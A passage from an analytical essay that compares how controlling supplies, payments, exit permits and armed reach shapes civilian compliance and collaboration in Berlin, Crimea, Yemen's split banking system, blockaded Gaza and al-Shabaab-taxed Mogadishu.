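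Even if every answer was sincere, the New Year poll would be weak evidence about the blackout's effect. A few days earlier, the same pollster had reported that 93 percent of Crimeans backed joining Russia, according to TASS's *Only 10% of Crimeans are discontent with situation after reunification with Russia* (2015). Almost the same share then rejected the contract, so at best the poll measured views on sovereignty a second time.

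The three or four months in the second question matched Russia's plans for replacing the supply. Russia was laying cables from its own grid under the Kerch Strait, which separates Crimea from the Russian mainland. The first cable began carrying electricity in December 2015, and Russia completed the link in May 2016. Crimeans who said they could wait were therefore waiting for a supply line that Russia was already building.

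### Refusing a person and refusing a government

West Berlin is stronger evidence than Crimea because people there could act on their preferences individually. A West Berliner could register with the Soviets without anyone else's agreement, but a Crimean who wanted Ukrainian electricity could not sign the contract and had nothing to offer Ukraine in return for restoring the supply. The blackout put equal pressure on opponents and supporters of the annexation, and gave neither group a reason to help Ukraine.

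The evidence of public opinion also differs. West Berliners voted in a competitive election, although one party stayed out, while Crimeans answered a state pollster. The airlift that replaced West Berlin's blocked supplies needed hundreds of planes and could have failed in a bad winter. The Kerch cables that replaced Ukrainian power took months to build, but they were cheap to use afterwards and Ukraine could not switch them off.

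In both places, though, the side that controlled the territory could replace enough of the lost supplies. Neither case therefore shows whether a cut-off fails against people who have no other source.

### Without planes or cables

If the airlift had failed, West Berlin's official reserves would have run out by about August 1948, although smuggled food would have made them last longer. Far more people would almost certainly have registered for rations in the east, because few parents would let a child starve rather than register there. But the Soviets would have had to feed up to two million more people, and Origins doubts that they had the supplies. Cutting off food can bring people to a rival provider only if that provider has food to give. Otherwise it causes famine and, very likely, lasting hatred.

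The western governments might have given way before it came to that. Without a way to feed the city, Truman would have found it much harder to overrule his advisers, and the garrisons might have left. Soviet troops and police would then have moved in. The blockade would have helped them take the city, but ordinary territorial control would easily explain any informers they recruited there.

Without the cables, the decision would have fallen to Moscow, since only it could accept Ukraine's terms. Russia could have shipped in generators and fuel, at some expense, or signed. Signing would have been a real concession by a government, but it would not have given Ukraine any informers in Crimea. It is harder to guess what people would do during a long cut-off with poor substitutes and none of the other side's soldiers in their streets. Gaza, which got most of its electricity from Israel, is closer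 to that position.

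## Yemen's banks between Houthi guns and the international payment system

In Berlin and Crimea, whoever held the territory could replace much of what the other side cut off. The Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement that holds Yemen's capital, Sanaa, could not fully replace the foreign banks that handle payments for the country's imports. Their opponent, the internationally recognised government based in the southern port of Aden, has legal authority over Yemeni banks' connections to those foreign banks. The two sides gave the same Yemeni banks conflicting orders.

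### Two central banks and two rials

In September 2016 Yemen's president decreed that the central bank would move from Sanaa to Aden. The Houthis kept the Sanaa bank running under their own governor, so the country has had two central banks since. The Sanaa bank lost its connection to SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, that November. The Aden bank was connected the following April, but according to *Supporting Trade Finance in Yemen Amid Uncertainty* (Al-Awlaqi and Abdulrahman, 2026), it had too little experience and foreign currency to make the link useful.

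The currency also split when the government in Aden printed new banknotes and the Houthis banned them. People in Houthi areas went on using the old, badly worn notes. By June 2024 a dollar cost about 530 rials in Sanaa and 1,800 in Aden, according to ABC News' *Fight for control of Yemen's banks between rebels, government*. The Houthis hold their rate steady by restricting transfers and punishing money changers who ignore the rate.

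Most banks stayed in Sanaa because their business was there. ACAPS (2021), which analyses humanitarian crises, reported in January 2021 that 70 percent of the population lived in Houthi territory and that every major bank had its headquarters there. In *The Fate of Depositors' Funds in Yemeni banks sanctioned by Washington*, Al-Shadli (2025) quotes an Aden economist who estimated that the north accounted for 80 percent of commercial banks' activity. The banks had also lent heavily to the state by buying treasury bills, which the Sanaa central bank controlled.

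Yemen imports about 90 percent of its staple foods, and foreign sellers want to be paid in dollars. An importer's bank can issue a letter of credit, which guarantees payment once the goods have shipped. To honour it, the bank needs a correspondent, a foreign bank that holds an account for it and pays on its behalf, usually on instructions sent through SWIFT. A correspondent in New York or Frankfurt can drop a Yemeni bank without sending anyone to Yemen, and many did so after the war began. By 2017 Yemeni banks could send payments abroad only through Lebanese banks, which later collapsed.

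Importers turned to money changers and hawala, informal networks of brokers who pay out money in one place and settle with each other later. Cash circulating outside the banks grew from 811 billion rials in 2014 to 3.3 trillion in 2024, though inflation explains part of the increase. Only 12 percent of Yemeni adults use formal financial services. A threat to the banks therefore affects importers and aid agencies directly, but it affects most Yemenis only through prices, wages and remittances.

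Neither side clearly won an early dispute over the banks, which could obey the authorities in Aden only as far as the Houthis allowed. In November 2022 Aden ordered banks to connect to a SWIFT reporting tool, and the Houthis reluctantly allowed it because they feared complete isolation. When Aden then asked the banks for data on their operations, the Houthis warned them not to hand it over.

### The relocation order of 2024

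The dispute came to a head on 31 March 2024, when the Sanaa central bank introduced a new 100-rial coin to replace worn-out notes. The Sana'a Center's *Sana'a Introduces New Currency in Central Bank Face-off* described the move as threatening a currency war. Two days later, the governor of Aden's central bank, Ahmed Ghaleb, gave banks based in Sanaa 60 days to move their headquarters to Aden or face action under the money-laundering law, according to the Yemeni Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Central Bank of Yemen notifies banks in Sana'a to relocate their HQs* (2024).

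Less than a week before the deadline, no bank had officially accepted or rejected the order to move headquarters, according to *The Aden CBY's Deadline for Banks to Move their Headquarters* (Al-Shadli, 2024). The banks' silence is understandable, since either answer would have angered someone who could ruin them.

On 30 May the central bank in Aden told banks and money changers to stop dealing with six large banks that had not moved from Sanaa. The Houthis responded by banning 13 banks in Aden, so people in Houthi areas could no longer use them to receive remittances or to withdraw or deposit money, Dawn (2024) reported. The central bank then revoked the six banks' licences in a circular dated 7 July. It emailed the circular instead of publishing it, to leave room for mediators, and let the banks' branches in government areas stay open, according to Arab News' *Yemen's Central Bank revokes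 licenses of 6 Sanaa banks*.

Reports differ on whether the six banks actually lost access to SWIFT. The National's *Swift system restored in Houthi-held areas under Yemen de-escalation deal* (2024) reported that they had, whereas the Sana'a Center's *Saudis Give In to Houthi Pressure, Force CBY-Aden to Back Down* describes only a threat to cut them off. Either way, the banks had little time to learn how losing SWIFT would affect them.

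The Houthi leader, Abdelmalek al-Houthi, threatened in two speeches to resume attacks on Saudi Arabia, which pays for much of what the Yemeni government does. The Houthis also privately threatened Yemeni ports and airports. They had already seized four planes from the national airline, Yemenia, according to Argus Media's *Yemen warring factions reach UN-mediated financial deal*.

According to the Sana'a Center's anonymous sources, the Saudi ambassador first threatened Ghaleb and offered him inducements, but Ghaleb refused to yield. The ambassador then summoned the government's ruling council, called the bank's decision "a declaration of war" and said that Riyadh would stop all funding unless Aden reversed it. The council gave in quickly, and Ghaleb offered his resignation. The UN envoy had also asked for a delay, and there were humanitarian reasons for one, because cutting off the banks could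 have interrupted food imports and aid.

According to the *Statement by the Office of the UN Special Envoy for Yemen*, the two sides told the envoy on 22 July that they had agreed to cancel all recent measures against banks and not to take similar ones in future. The office also said that Saudi Arabia played an important part in the deal.

Armed force prevailed in this dispute, but indirectly. The decisive Houthi threat was against Saudi territory rather than the banks, and it worked because Saudi Arabia had financial control over the government that controlled access to payments. The government in Aden might have held out longer with its own income, but it had lost that in late 2022, when Houthi drone attacks on its oil terminals stopped its exports.

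### American sanctions and the move to Aden

The United States was not bound by Aden's agreement. In January 2025 the US Treasury put Yemen Kuwait Bank on the sanctions list that it later used against the ICC judges. On 4 March the State Department redesignated the Houthis as a Foreign Terrorist Organization, so any bank under their control risked being sanctioned too. Eleven days later the Aden central bank named eight Sanaa-based banks that had given written notice that they were moving their headquarters and operations. Its *Clarification Announcement* (Central Bank of Yemen, 2025) said they were moving to avoid American sanctions.

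Four of the eight were among the six that had lost their licences in 2024 and had not moved. The other two of the six were Yemen Kuwait Bank and the International Bank of Yemen. The Treasury sanctioned the International Bank on 17 April, accusing it of letting the Houthis use its SWIFT connection, helping them confiscate opponents' assets and refusing requests from Aden for information about the confiscations. If that is accurate, the bank actively collaborated with the armed group that controlled its head office. The bank said the sanctions were political.

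The International Bank, which held the most customer deposits in Yemen, still refused to leave Sanaa. It lost access to SWIFT, Western Union and MoneyGram, according to Sana'Center's *Food Security Deteriorates Amid Aid Cuts, Sanctions, Conflict, Inflation*, and the American notice (OFAC, 2025) warned that foreign banks dealing with it could also be sanctioned. This was about as severe as a payment threat can get. The bank may have stayed because about 80 percent of its financial assets were tied up in treasury bills that the Houthis controlled, and leaving could have meant giving them up.

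The other banks seem to have moved, at least in some sense. Al-Shadli found no sign in late April that any move had begun, and no bank had announced one. But Al-Awlaqi and Abdulrahman write that nearly all banks had transferred their main operations by July. Their source is a single senior banking official in Aden, where officials had good reason to report success. In November the World Bank (2025) still described banks as relocating.

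In late June the Sanaa central bank ordered financial institutions to stop dealing with Al-Kuraimi, one of the eight departing banks, and set off a run on it, according to Sana'a Center (2025). The timing suggests that the Houthis were retaliating. They were using a cut-off of their own, and money changers in Sanaa had to take it seriously because Houthi police could reach them.

Both the severity and the source of the payment threat changed between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the Houthis made Aden back down by threatening Saudi Arabia, which funds it. In 2025 the decision lay with the United States, which was already bombing the Houthis, and a threat to attack Saudi airports was unlikely to get a bank off an American list. The bombing also makes this a poor test of payments alone, because banks may have judged that the Houthis were losing. It looks at least as likely that the payment threat succeeded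 because the Houthis could not coerce the United States with missiles.

### The people and deposits left in Sanaa

From March 2024, before anyone had ordered the banks to move, people in Houthi areas could not get money out of their accounts. Several economists told the Associated Press, in a story carried by LatestLY, that the Sanaa central bank had informally stopped releasing commercial banks' deposits. Aden's order of 30 May led some banks to refuse even the small withdrawals they had previously allowed, and FEWS NET (2024), a famine-monitoring service, reported unprecedented protests.

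Moving a head office did not help customers whose money was frozen in Sanaa, and living in government territory did not help them much either. Al-Shadli interviewed a customer who had been trying since May 2024 to withdraw the equivalent of $4,000 from the International Bank. Dozens of others gathered outside the bank's branch in government-held Aden that June.

Much less is known about bank staff. Al-Shadli's economist said the Houthis threatened banks that tried to comply with Aden, but accounts of the dispute rarely say what happened to particular managers. The detentions most often linked to the dispute were of Yemenis who worked for the UN, the United States and other foreign organisations. In early June 2024 the Houthis raided homes in Sanaa and seized more than 50 of them. An embassy official connected this to the central bank's move, according to Arab News' *Houthis abduct 50 Yemeni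 employees of UN, US organizations* (2024). That is one official's reading, and the Houthis have detained aid workers at other times too. By September 2026 they were holding more than 73 UN and international staff, according to *خطوط صنعاء الحمراء* (2026) from Khabar Agency, an outlet hostile to them.

Bank managers could infer the risk from this without seeing a colleague arrested. A manager who moved to Aden might leave relatives, a house and several hundred employees in Sanaa. The Aden central bank promised banks "all forms of possible support and protection", but it had no police in Sanaa to provide that protection.

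### One bank with two managements

The best-documented move is by the Yemen Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which is 51 percent state-owned and was not among the eight. It announced its relocation in July 2025. Yemen Monitor's *One Year After Leaving Houthi-Controlled Areas, YCBRD Announces Resumption of Operations* reports that the bank's board did not meet the Aden governor until June 2026, when they discussed systems that were still being prepared. The bank said only then that it was ready to resume business from Aden.

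Meanwhile, the bank kept operating in Sanaa under managers appointed by the Houthis. In August 2026 these managers began selling its property, vehicles and safes, according to banking sources quoted in *مصادر: قيادات حوثية تبدأ بيع أصول البنك اليمني للإنشاء والتعمير* (2026) by NewsYemen, another anti-Houthi outlet. If the report is right, the bank's name and legal headquarters moved to Aden while the Houthis kept its buildings and their contents.

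Its new position was also insecure. According to NewsYemen, the Aden management was making final arrangements at the end of July to reopen in Mokha, a Red Sea port. Six weeks later, the Houthis were fighting for that stretch of coast and government forces were retreating, according to the Greek site Bankingnews.gr (2026).

Accounts of the dispute name eleven Sanaa-based banks. Eight gave notice in March 2025, and the Reconstruction Bank announced its move that July. The International Bank refused, and Yemen Kuwait Bank said its local business was continuing. None is known to have closed, although one Yemeni economist called the International Bank "almost bankrupt". The counts at each stage are approximate.

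| Date | What the banks had done | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Late May 2024 | None had openly accepted or refused the order | Al-Shadli |
| July 2024 | Six lost their licences for staying, then had them restored | Sana'a Center |
| March 2025 | Eight had given written notice of moving | Central Bank of Yemen |
| Late April 2025 | One had refused; no move was confirmed | Al-Shadli |
| July 2025 | "Nearly all" had moved their main operations | One official, quoted by Al-Awlaqi and Abdulrahman |
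| August 2026 | At least one was split between two managements | NewsYemen |

### Did the banks really move?

On one reading, armed control kept the banks in place until the payment threat became severe enough to make them leave. The dates fit this reading, since the same four banks that ignored Aden in 2024 gave notice that they were leaving within two weeks of the terrorist designation. Al-Awlaqi and Abdulrahman say the moves ended Houthi dominance over the banks' main operations, and that the banks have since complied better with American and anti-money-laundering rules. Where compliance means reporting on customers, it is collaboration, as it was for the banks that enforced the ICC sanctions.

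The other reading is that the banks moved only on paper, while their staff and deposits stayed under Houthi control. The Reconstruction Bank's lost year and the frozen money support this, as does some of Al-Awlaqi and Abdulrahman's own evidence. A senior banker in Aden told them in October 2025 that the Houthis were still ordering banks to finance imports for front companies. In August the Sanaa central bank had forbidden banks under Houthi control to use Aden's new system for approving import payments. In October 2026 it was taking cash out of commercial banks and exchange shops and hiding it, according to banking sources quoted by Al-Montasaf (2026), which is also anti-Houthi.

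The two readings may be right about different parts of a bank. The few people with the passwords to send foreign payments can work from Aden, but the bank cannot move its branches, borrowers and banknotes there. This would explain why the payment threat could move head offices while leaving most customers dealing with the Houthis.

On 4 December 2026, the central bank in Aden suspended the licences of 11 exchange firms and agents in its own territory and ordered their premises closed, according to المنتصف نت's *البنك المركزي اليمني يوقف تراخيص 11 شركة صرافة ويغلق مقراتها في عدن* (2026). In Sanaa in 2024, by contrast, it could cancel a bank's licence, but the bank stayed open.

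Better evidence would come from inside the banks, and the most useful would be where the people who approve SWIFT messages work and whether anyone in Sanaa can still log in to the main customer database. The central bank in Aden should know, because it required banks to physically move their senior managers, data and systems there. Payrolls would show whether other staff moved too, or whether the banks only sent a manager to a rented office.

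How relocated banks respond to conflicting orders would be a stronger test of control than any inventory. If the Houthis tell a relocated bank to pay for a front company's shipment, a failed payment would show that control has shifted, while a completed one would show that the move was mostly nominal. The Aden banker reported the conflicting orders but not how the banks responded. The central bank promised certificates to banks that completed the move. A published list of those banks, with dates and inspectors' findings for each site, would be better evidence than another announcement that nearly all banks have moved.

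## Gaza from 2005 to 2023: control of services and exits without a garrison

Israel finished withdrawing its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in September 2005 and had no garrison there until it invaded after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. During that time, it still controlled most of the exits and many of the services Gazans depended on, and Gazans had few substitutes.

During those years Israel restricted trade, fuel and travel for the whole population, partly to weaken Hamas. It also decided case by case who could leave, including patients who needed treatment unavailable in Gaza. Unlike the general restrictions, these exit permits allowed Israeli officials to bargain with one person at a time.

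### Who controlled what

Hamas, an armed Islamist movement, won the Palestinian election of 2006 and drove its rival Fatah out of Gaza in June 2007. From then on it ran Gaza's police, courts and prisons. Fatah continued to govern parts of the West Bank through the Palestinian Authority.

The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* quotes UN investigators on what Israel still controlled from outside Gaza. Israel controlled Gaza's airspace, territorial waters, land crossings into Israel, water and electricity supply, and customs duties. Gaza used Israeli currency, and Palestinian phone companies depended on Israel for radio frequencies.

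Egypt governed the Rafah crossing in the south. According to Ynet's *Experts warn of Israeli intelligence lapses*, Egyptian soldiers and Hamas members manned that border. Israel also had some influence there because it controlled the population registry. Only Palestinians with passports could cross, and only people on the registry could get one.

Israel could decide how much fuel entered Gaza, but not who received it. Its defence ministry complained in 2008 that Hamas was stopping fuel from reaching its destination. If that is right, Hamas could shift some of the burden of Israel's fuel cuts onto civilians.

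### Was Gaza still occupied?

Lawyers disagree about whether Israel's remote control amounted to a military occupation. An occupying power must ensure that the population's basic needs are met and accept relief supplies if the population runs short. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, a place is occupied if an enemy army has established its authority there and can exercise it. Lawyers traditionally took this to require troops on the ground.

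Israel says the occupation ended at midnight on 12 September 2005. The defence ministry stated this in a letter reprinted in *Holding Health to Ransom* (Yaron, 2008), a report for Physicians for Human Rights-Israel (PHR-Israel). The ministry cited *Al-Bassiouni*, a case on fuel cuts in which the Israeli Supreme Court held that Israel had no general duty to look after Gazans' welfare. The court based Israel's remaining duties partly on the laws of war and its control of the border crossings.

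PHR-Israel replied that Israel was still the occupying power because it had effective control of Gaza's air, sea, crossings, fuel and electricity. Israel's critics also disagreed with one another. In 2011 the Israeli human rights group Gisha argued that the law of occupation applied only where Israel directly exercised governmental powers. Al-Haq objected that Israel remained the occupying power in Gaza.

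In 2024 the International Court of Justice took a position closer to Gisha's. It held that an occupier can keep control without troops in the territory if it can enforce its authority, "including by making its physical presence felt within a reasonable time". The court found that Israel had kept enough authority over Gaza that the withdrawal did not entirely release it from the law of occupation, and that its obligations were "commensurate with the degree of its effective control".

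In a second opinion in 2025, after Israeli troops had returned, the court expressly called Israel an occupying power in Gaza. The law professor Raphaël van Steenberghe, in the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Obligations of Israel Advisory Opinion*, doubts that the court needed this label. He also notes that making the whole law of occupation depend on the degree of control remains highly controversial.

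The 2024 opinion gives only limited support to the idea that infrastructure can replace a garrison. The court's test requires an army that can return. The court's own examples of the authority Israel had kept were borders, movement, trade taxes and a military buffer zone, but not electricity or water. The court was also considering who owes duties to Gazans, which is a different question from whom Gazans would help.

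### The blockade and support for Hamas

In September 2007 the Israeli government declared Gaza hostile territory. It banned exports, allowed in only a short list of goods and began to reduce supplies of fuel and electricity. In June 2010, after its navy clashed with activists sailing to Gaza, it eased the rules considerably, although many restrictions remained.

*How Civilian Attitudes Respond to the State's Violence* (Loewenthal, Miaari and Abrahams, 2021) is the most careful study of how the blockade affected public opinion. It uses Palestinian opinion polls from 1998 to 2011, each covering about 1,300 adults, and classifies the factions people supported as militant, such as Hamas, or moderate, such as Fatah. It then compares the difference in factional support between Gaza and the West Bank during the blockade with the difference at other times. If support in the two places would otherwise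 have moved in parallel, any change in that difference is an effect of the blockade.

The blockade appeared to backfire slightly. Gazans' odds of supporting a militant faction over a moderate one rose by a factor of about 1.4 relative to West Bankers' odds. In a simpler analysis, support for militants rose by about nine percentage points. But the effect was no longer statistically significant once Loewenthal and colleagues allowed for a separate long-term trend in Gaza, so Gazan opinion may already have been moving that way. They conclude that Israeli policy had little lasting effect on support for militants in either direction.

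Gazans may also have hidden their views from pollsters after Hamas took over. But according to the study, 30 to 40 percent still said they supported moderate factions, mainly Fatah, which suggests that many were willing to disagree with their rulers.

Other evidence also gives little sign that the blockade turned people against Hamas. *Is Israel's Blockade Worth Fighting For* (Jamal and Robbins) found that Palestinians viewed Hamas more favorably than when the blockade began, though a comparison over time cannot separate the blockade's effect from that of other events. *Aid and Radicalization* (Loewenthal, Miaari and Hoeffler) found that poorer people in districts receiving aid from religious charities were more likely to support Hamas. Hardship may therefore give local aid providers a chance to win support, although the charities may have chosen districts where Hamas was already popular.

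Yet many Gazans were unhappy with Hamas. Khalil Shikaki, who has polled there for decades, writes in Time's *What the Anti-Hamas Protests in Gaza Actually Mean* that Hamas never had majority support in Gaza. A survey taken shortly before the October 2023 attack, described in Arab Barometer's *What Palestinians Really Think of Hamas*, found that the vast majority of Gazans were frustrated with the Hamas government. According to the Wilson Center, 31 percent blamed the lack of food on government mismanagement and only 16 percent on outside sanctions.

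Those answers are close to what the blockade's supporters would have wanted, but the discontent did not bring down Hamas, and the answers did not show any willingness to help Israel. This fits well with Kalyvas's argument that control tends to override sympathies. A Gazan who blamed Hamas for the price of bread still lived under its police and could not get the blockade lifted by changing their mind. Disliking Hamas is also very different from informing on it, and none of these surveys measured collaboration.

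Israel also tried loosening the restrictions. From 2018 to 2021 it allowed Qatari money, larger fishing zones and entry permits for merchants in return for restraint by Hamas. Israel Hayom's *Failure in handling intelligence* (2025) reported that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, criticised this policy in its inquiry into the October attack. The inquiry found that Qatari funds had reached Hamas's military wing and that the quiet had allowed the group to grow stronger. The concessions may have secured some compliance from Hamas, but it was temporary and hid preparations for war.

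### What patients said happened at Erez

Patients who needed treatment outside Gaza usually had to leave through Erez, the northern crossing into Israel. The Palestinian authorities sent each request to Israeli officials, who passed it to the Shin Bet for a security check. The Shin Bet's opinion almost always decided the outcome. After Rafah closed in June 2007, referrals through Erez roughly doubled. PHR-Israel reported that the share of patients refused rose from 10 percent in the first half of 2007 to 35 percent a year later.

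From July 2007, patients began telling PHR-Israel that Shin Bet officers at Erez had asked them for information. In one year, the group collected 32 affidavits from people who said they could not leave because they had refused to cooperate, according to IRIN's *ISRAEL-OPT* (2008). Officers typically began with general questions about Gaza and then asked about relatives, neighbours and members of armed groups.

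One man with cancer needed a scan that Gaza's hospitals could not do. He said an officer told him that the disease would soon spread to his brain and that he could wait for Rafah to open if he would not help. He received his permit only after ten hours at the crossing, by which time the radioactive material for the scan had decayed. A woman with an eye condition said an officer gave her a phone number and offered to let her into an Israeli hospital if she agreed to report any attacks she saw or heard about. A third patient, a student, said he turned down cash for his university fees.

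The Shin Bet denied the accusation in a reply sent through the prime minister's office. It said that the only information it made permits conditional on was reliable information about the applicant's health, and that the questioning was meant to assess the danger each applicant posed. It pointed to two women who had obtained permits on false medical grounds in 2007 and planned suicide bombings in Tel Aviv and Netanya. The defence ministry added that the number of people leaving Gaza for treatment in Israel had risen from 9,520 in 2006 to 15,148 in 2007. This increase is compatible with a higher refusal rate, because many more people were applying.

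PHR-Israel took the matter to Israel's High Court on behalf of 11 patients. The judges noted the security services' assurance that they did not exploit illness to obtain information, but did not rule on the practice. Five patients received permits during the case and one died waiting. Three others reached Egypt after a breach in the border wall at Rafah in January 2008, and two were treated in Gaza.

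The affidavits come from an organisation that was campaigning against the practice, and most of the patients are anonymous. Questions about a patient's relatives could be part of a genuine security check, but a request to phone in reports after returning home is harder to explain that way. Similar complaints continued for years. *Israel is accused of "blackmailing" patients from Gaza Strip* (Traubmann, 2012) reported that a 43-year-old man was summoned for an interview when he needed knee treatment. Officers therefore probably asked some patients to inform, but it is less certain that the Shin Bet had a policy of refusing those who said no.

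The number who agreed is unknown. People who accepted such an offer had strong reasons not to tell a human rights group, so almost all the affidavits come from people who refused.

There is much less evidence about workers. The Yeshiva World's *How Gaza Went Dark*, which relays an Israeli press report, says that the Shin Bet lost important chances to recruit sources when Gazan labourers largely stopped entering Israel. This suggests that work permits had been useful for recruitment, but it does not show that anyone had to inform to keep one.

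From late 2007, the Israeli army also expected PHR-Israel to tell patients when to come for questioning, and it closed a patient's file if the group refused. After the court declined to intervene, PHR-Israel began informing patients about the questioning and letting them choose whether to go. The group depended on the army to consider its requests, much as itch.io depended on its payment processors, and like itch.io it partly complied.

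### Why a permit could buy what a blockade could not

The blockade, like the Crimean blackout, offered no reward for informing, because an informer would have had the same fuel shortage as everyone else. But Israel could give an exit permit to one person in exchange for information, much as the Soviets could offer rations to any West Berliner who registered. A patient who might die without a permit also had far more to gain from it than a West Berliner had from a ration card.

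An earlier study of house demolitions (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2010) supports the distinction. According to Loewenthal and colleagues, it found that demolishing the homes of suicide bombers discouraged further attacks, while demolitions unrelated to the owner's actions led to more. But demolition requires soldiers, and discouraging attacks is different from recruiting informers.

Permits also suited recruitment because a patient had a legitimate reason to be at Erez, where an officer could make an offer without the neighbours hearing it. The Shin Bet, like the Vietcong in government-held hamlets, needed only a few helpers. If one patient in a hundred agreed, that could produce useful informers but would hardly show up in an opinion poll, so the surveys and the affidavits are compatible.

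The officers' leverage depended on the patient having no other way out. The remark about waiting for Rafah makes sense only because Rafah was closed, and once the wall there was open, three of the patients in the court case no longer needed Israel's permission. Some people also preferred to go without treatment. One man feared that his brother, who had a brain tumour, would be arrested or would inform on relatives, so he told PHR-Israel that his brother had died.

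### Informers whom Israel could not protect

Hamas policed Gaza, and an informer who returned there could face the death penalty for collaborating with Israel. During the war of July and August 2014, Hamas forces killed at least 23 Palestinians without trial and tortured dozens of others, according to an Amnesty International report described in The Algemeiner's *Hamas Accused of Using Gaza War as Cover for Executing Palestinians* (2015). Hamas presented many of the killings as attacks on collaborators. But Amnesty International's *Gaza* (2015) reports that at least 16 of the dead had been in Hamas custody since before the war, so they could hardly have been helping Israel during it. Amnesty concluded that the purpose was to take revenge and spread fear.

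The killings are therefore better evidence of how little Israel could do to protect its informers than of how many it had. Israel had aircraft over Gaza and controlled much of its electricity, but it could not use either to keep a suspected informer out of a Hamas prison. This supports the view that shielding is the hardest part of territorial control to replace.

Former Shin Bet officers told Israel Hayom (2024) that before the 2005 withdrawal they met their sources in person. Many were ordinary people, such as a barber or a grocer, who noticed what happened in their street. For some years after the withdrawal, officers could still smuggle sources in and out. By 2019, they said, Hamas had surrounded Gaza with a surveillance network that made this nearly impossible. Hamas also became skilled at finding informers and executed many of those it caught.

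One coordinator said that the number of sources in Gaza fell by about half between 2012 and 2023. The Shin Bet disputes that it neglected informers and says it has recruited many since 2021. Even if the coordinator is right, the withdrawal cannot fully explain the decline, because Israel had left seven years before 2012. Former officers also blame the agency for dropping its sources along the border and relying too much on technology. The inquiry cited limited access and remote operation. Ynet's *The policy that turned Hamas into a monster, the eroded deterrence* reported that a failed operation in 2018 had done lasting damage to the network.

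Technology did give the Shin Bet a warning. It could track Israeli SIM cards that Hamas's assault force used, and by 5 October 2023 about 45 of the group's devices were active. But 38 had been active during the 2022 holidays and 37 during Ramadan in 2023, and no attack had followed either time. The agency thought it was probably seeing another drill, or possibly defensive preparations. At about 3 a.m. on 7 October it warned other services of a possible attack, but could not say what kind.

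Officers also tried to contact some of their informers that night. Israel National News reported that one lied, another knew nothing, and others did not answer or were never called. Better placed informers might have explained what the SIM cards meant. But the Shin Bet believes that only a small circle around the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar made the final decision, so even a loyal informer outside that circle might not have known. The night shows that monitoring a network can reveal that something is happening without revealing what it is. It is weaker evidence about how many ordinary Gazans would have informed if Israel could have protected them.

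### The army on the other side of the fence

Gaza is hard to use as a test mainly because Israel could always attack. It enforced a no-go zone just inside the border and regularly carried out operations there. Between 2006 and 2014 it launched at least six larger offensives, and the one in 2014 damaged or destroyed about 17,000 homes. Gazans who dealt with Israeli officers knew this, so any help they gave cannot be credited to control of services and exits alone.

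The threat of force also makes it hard to know how Gazans would have reacted to the blockade alone. Loewenthal and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by accounting for deaths in each district. They found that support for militants rose after Palestinians were killed, but the rise faded within about three months. During the offensive of winter 2008–09, by contrast, Gazans moved towards moderate factions relative to West Bankers. Bombing may thus have made some people more hostile to Israel and others more cautious.

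Force was even closer at hand in the permit cases, because Israeli soldiers held Erez, took patients' identity cards and could arrest them. In May 2008 a father of nine with stomach cancer arrived for questioning, hoping it would lead to treatment in Tel Aviv. He waited nine hours without food or water, and then Israeli officers took him to a prison in Ashkelon.

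## Al-Shabaab's taxation of places it does not hold

In Gaza, Israel controlled services but could not protect its informers. Al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgency allied with al-Qaeda, is in nearly the opposite position in Mogadishu, the capital of Somalia. It does not run the city's port, banks or phone networks, but it has people there who can kill a shopkeeper for refusing to pay. The group still taxes the city, although African Union peacekeepers drove it out in 2011 and it now governs parts of the southern countryside from the town of Jilib.

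### How a demand reaches a business

Al-Shabaab's finance department demands that all but the smallest businesses pay 2.5 percent of their wealth each year as zakat, the charitable payment that Islam requires, so the group has to know what each business owns. Its intelligence wing, the Amniyat, keeps a registry of people's assets that extends into parts of Mogadishu, according to *What Al-Shabaab Understands About Somali Authority*, a 2026 opinion essay in African Arguments.

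*Commerce under siege* (2025), a study by GI-TOC, which researches organised crime, draws on more than 70 anonymous interviews in the city to describe where the information comes from. Port employees reportedly hand over cargo manifests. A property sale is legal only if a notary has documented it, and five notaries reportedly pass on details of property and vehicle sales. A junior municipal official reports who is buying and selling land, and keeps 5 percent of what the group collects.

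Al-Shabaab demands payment by telephone. Its callers give estate agents precise details of their own deals and an amount that they cannot negotiate. Businesses have more room to negotiate zakat, because they can dispute the group's valuation and show documents to support a lower one. In early 2024, callers told the owner of Mogadishu's SYL Hotel to pay $12,500 into a particular bank account. If this was zakat at 2.5 percent of his wealth, the group had valued that wealth at $500,000.

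A business owner who pays is only complying, but the notaries, port employees and municipal official are collaborating, since they supply information about other people. It is unclear how many do it for money and how many out of fear.

### One truck from Mogadishu to Kismayo

Bahadur (2022), in *Terror and taxes*, analysed 821 receipts that al-Shabaab's tax collectors issued to 19 drivers between 2015 and 2021. The receipts show what the group charged for a heavy truck to travel from Mogadishu to Kismayo, a port about 500 kilometres away, although it holds neither city.

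The owner first registers the truck with al-Shabaab, which charges between $100 and $500. Bahadur's researcher paid $300 to register an ordinary car. Owners typically register voluntarily, which saves the group the work of finding them. If the cargo came through Mogadishu's port, the importer also owes the group a tax on it.

At a checkpoint, the driver pays $300 to use the road and $650 for the goods, in cash dollars. The rates depend on the route and usually on the size of the vehicle, but rarely on what it carries. The receipt records the driver's name and phone number, the vehicle and the load. He shows it at later checkpoints and pays nothing more. Bahadur found no driver who had paid the same tax twice on one journey.

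A driver who avoids the checkpoint may receive a text message fining him twice the tax, which would be $1,900 for this truck. The group can also text him or the owner a summons to one of its courts, which are outside government-held areas. In June 2018 it killed six civilians and burned 11 vehicles over unpaid taxes. Auditors from the Amniyat also check the tax collectors' receipt books, and the penalty for stealing or overcharging can be as severe as the penalty for not paying.

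Only part of this taxation happens at a distance. The $950 is ordinary territorial taxation, because the road crosses land that al-Shabaab governs and armed men stand at the checkpoints. The vehicle registration, the import tax and the fines by text message reach into the cities. The checkpoints probably help al-Shabaab collect there too, because an importer who refuses a demand in Mogadishu still has to send trucks out of the city.

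### How much comes from government-held areas

GI-TOC cites a study that put al-Shabaab's revenue at $163.8 million for the Islamic year from August 2019 to August 2020. About a third of that, $56 million, came from Mogadishu. *Digital Governance and Security in the Horn of Africa* (Chonka 2025) cites a UN estimate of around $150 million for 2023. GI-TOC's own range is $120 million to $180 million a year, and African Arguments gives $100 million to $150 million.

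A 2018 estimate was only about $27 million, but it covered taxes alone and may have missed a lot, so it is weak evidence that revenue grew fivefold. Nobody outside the group has seen its full accounts.

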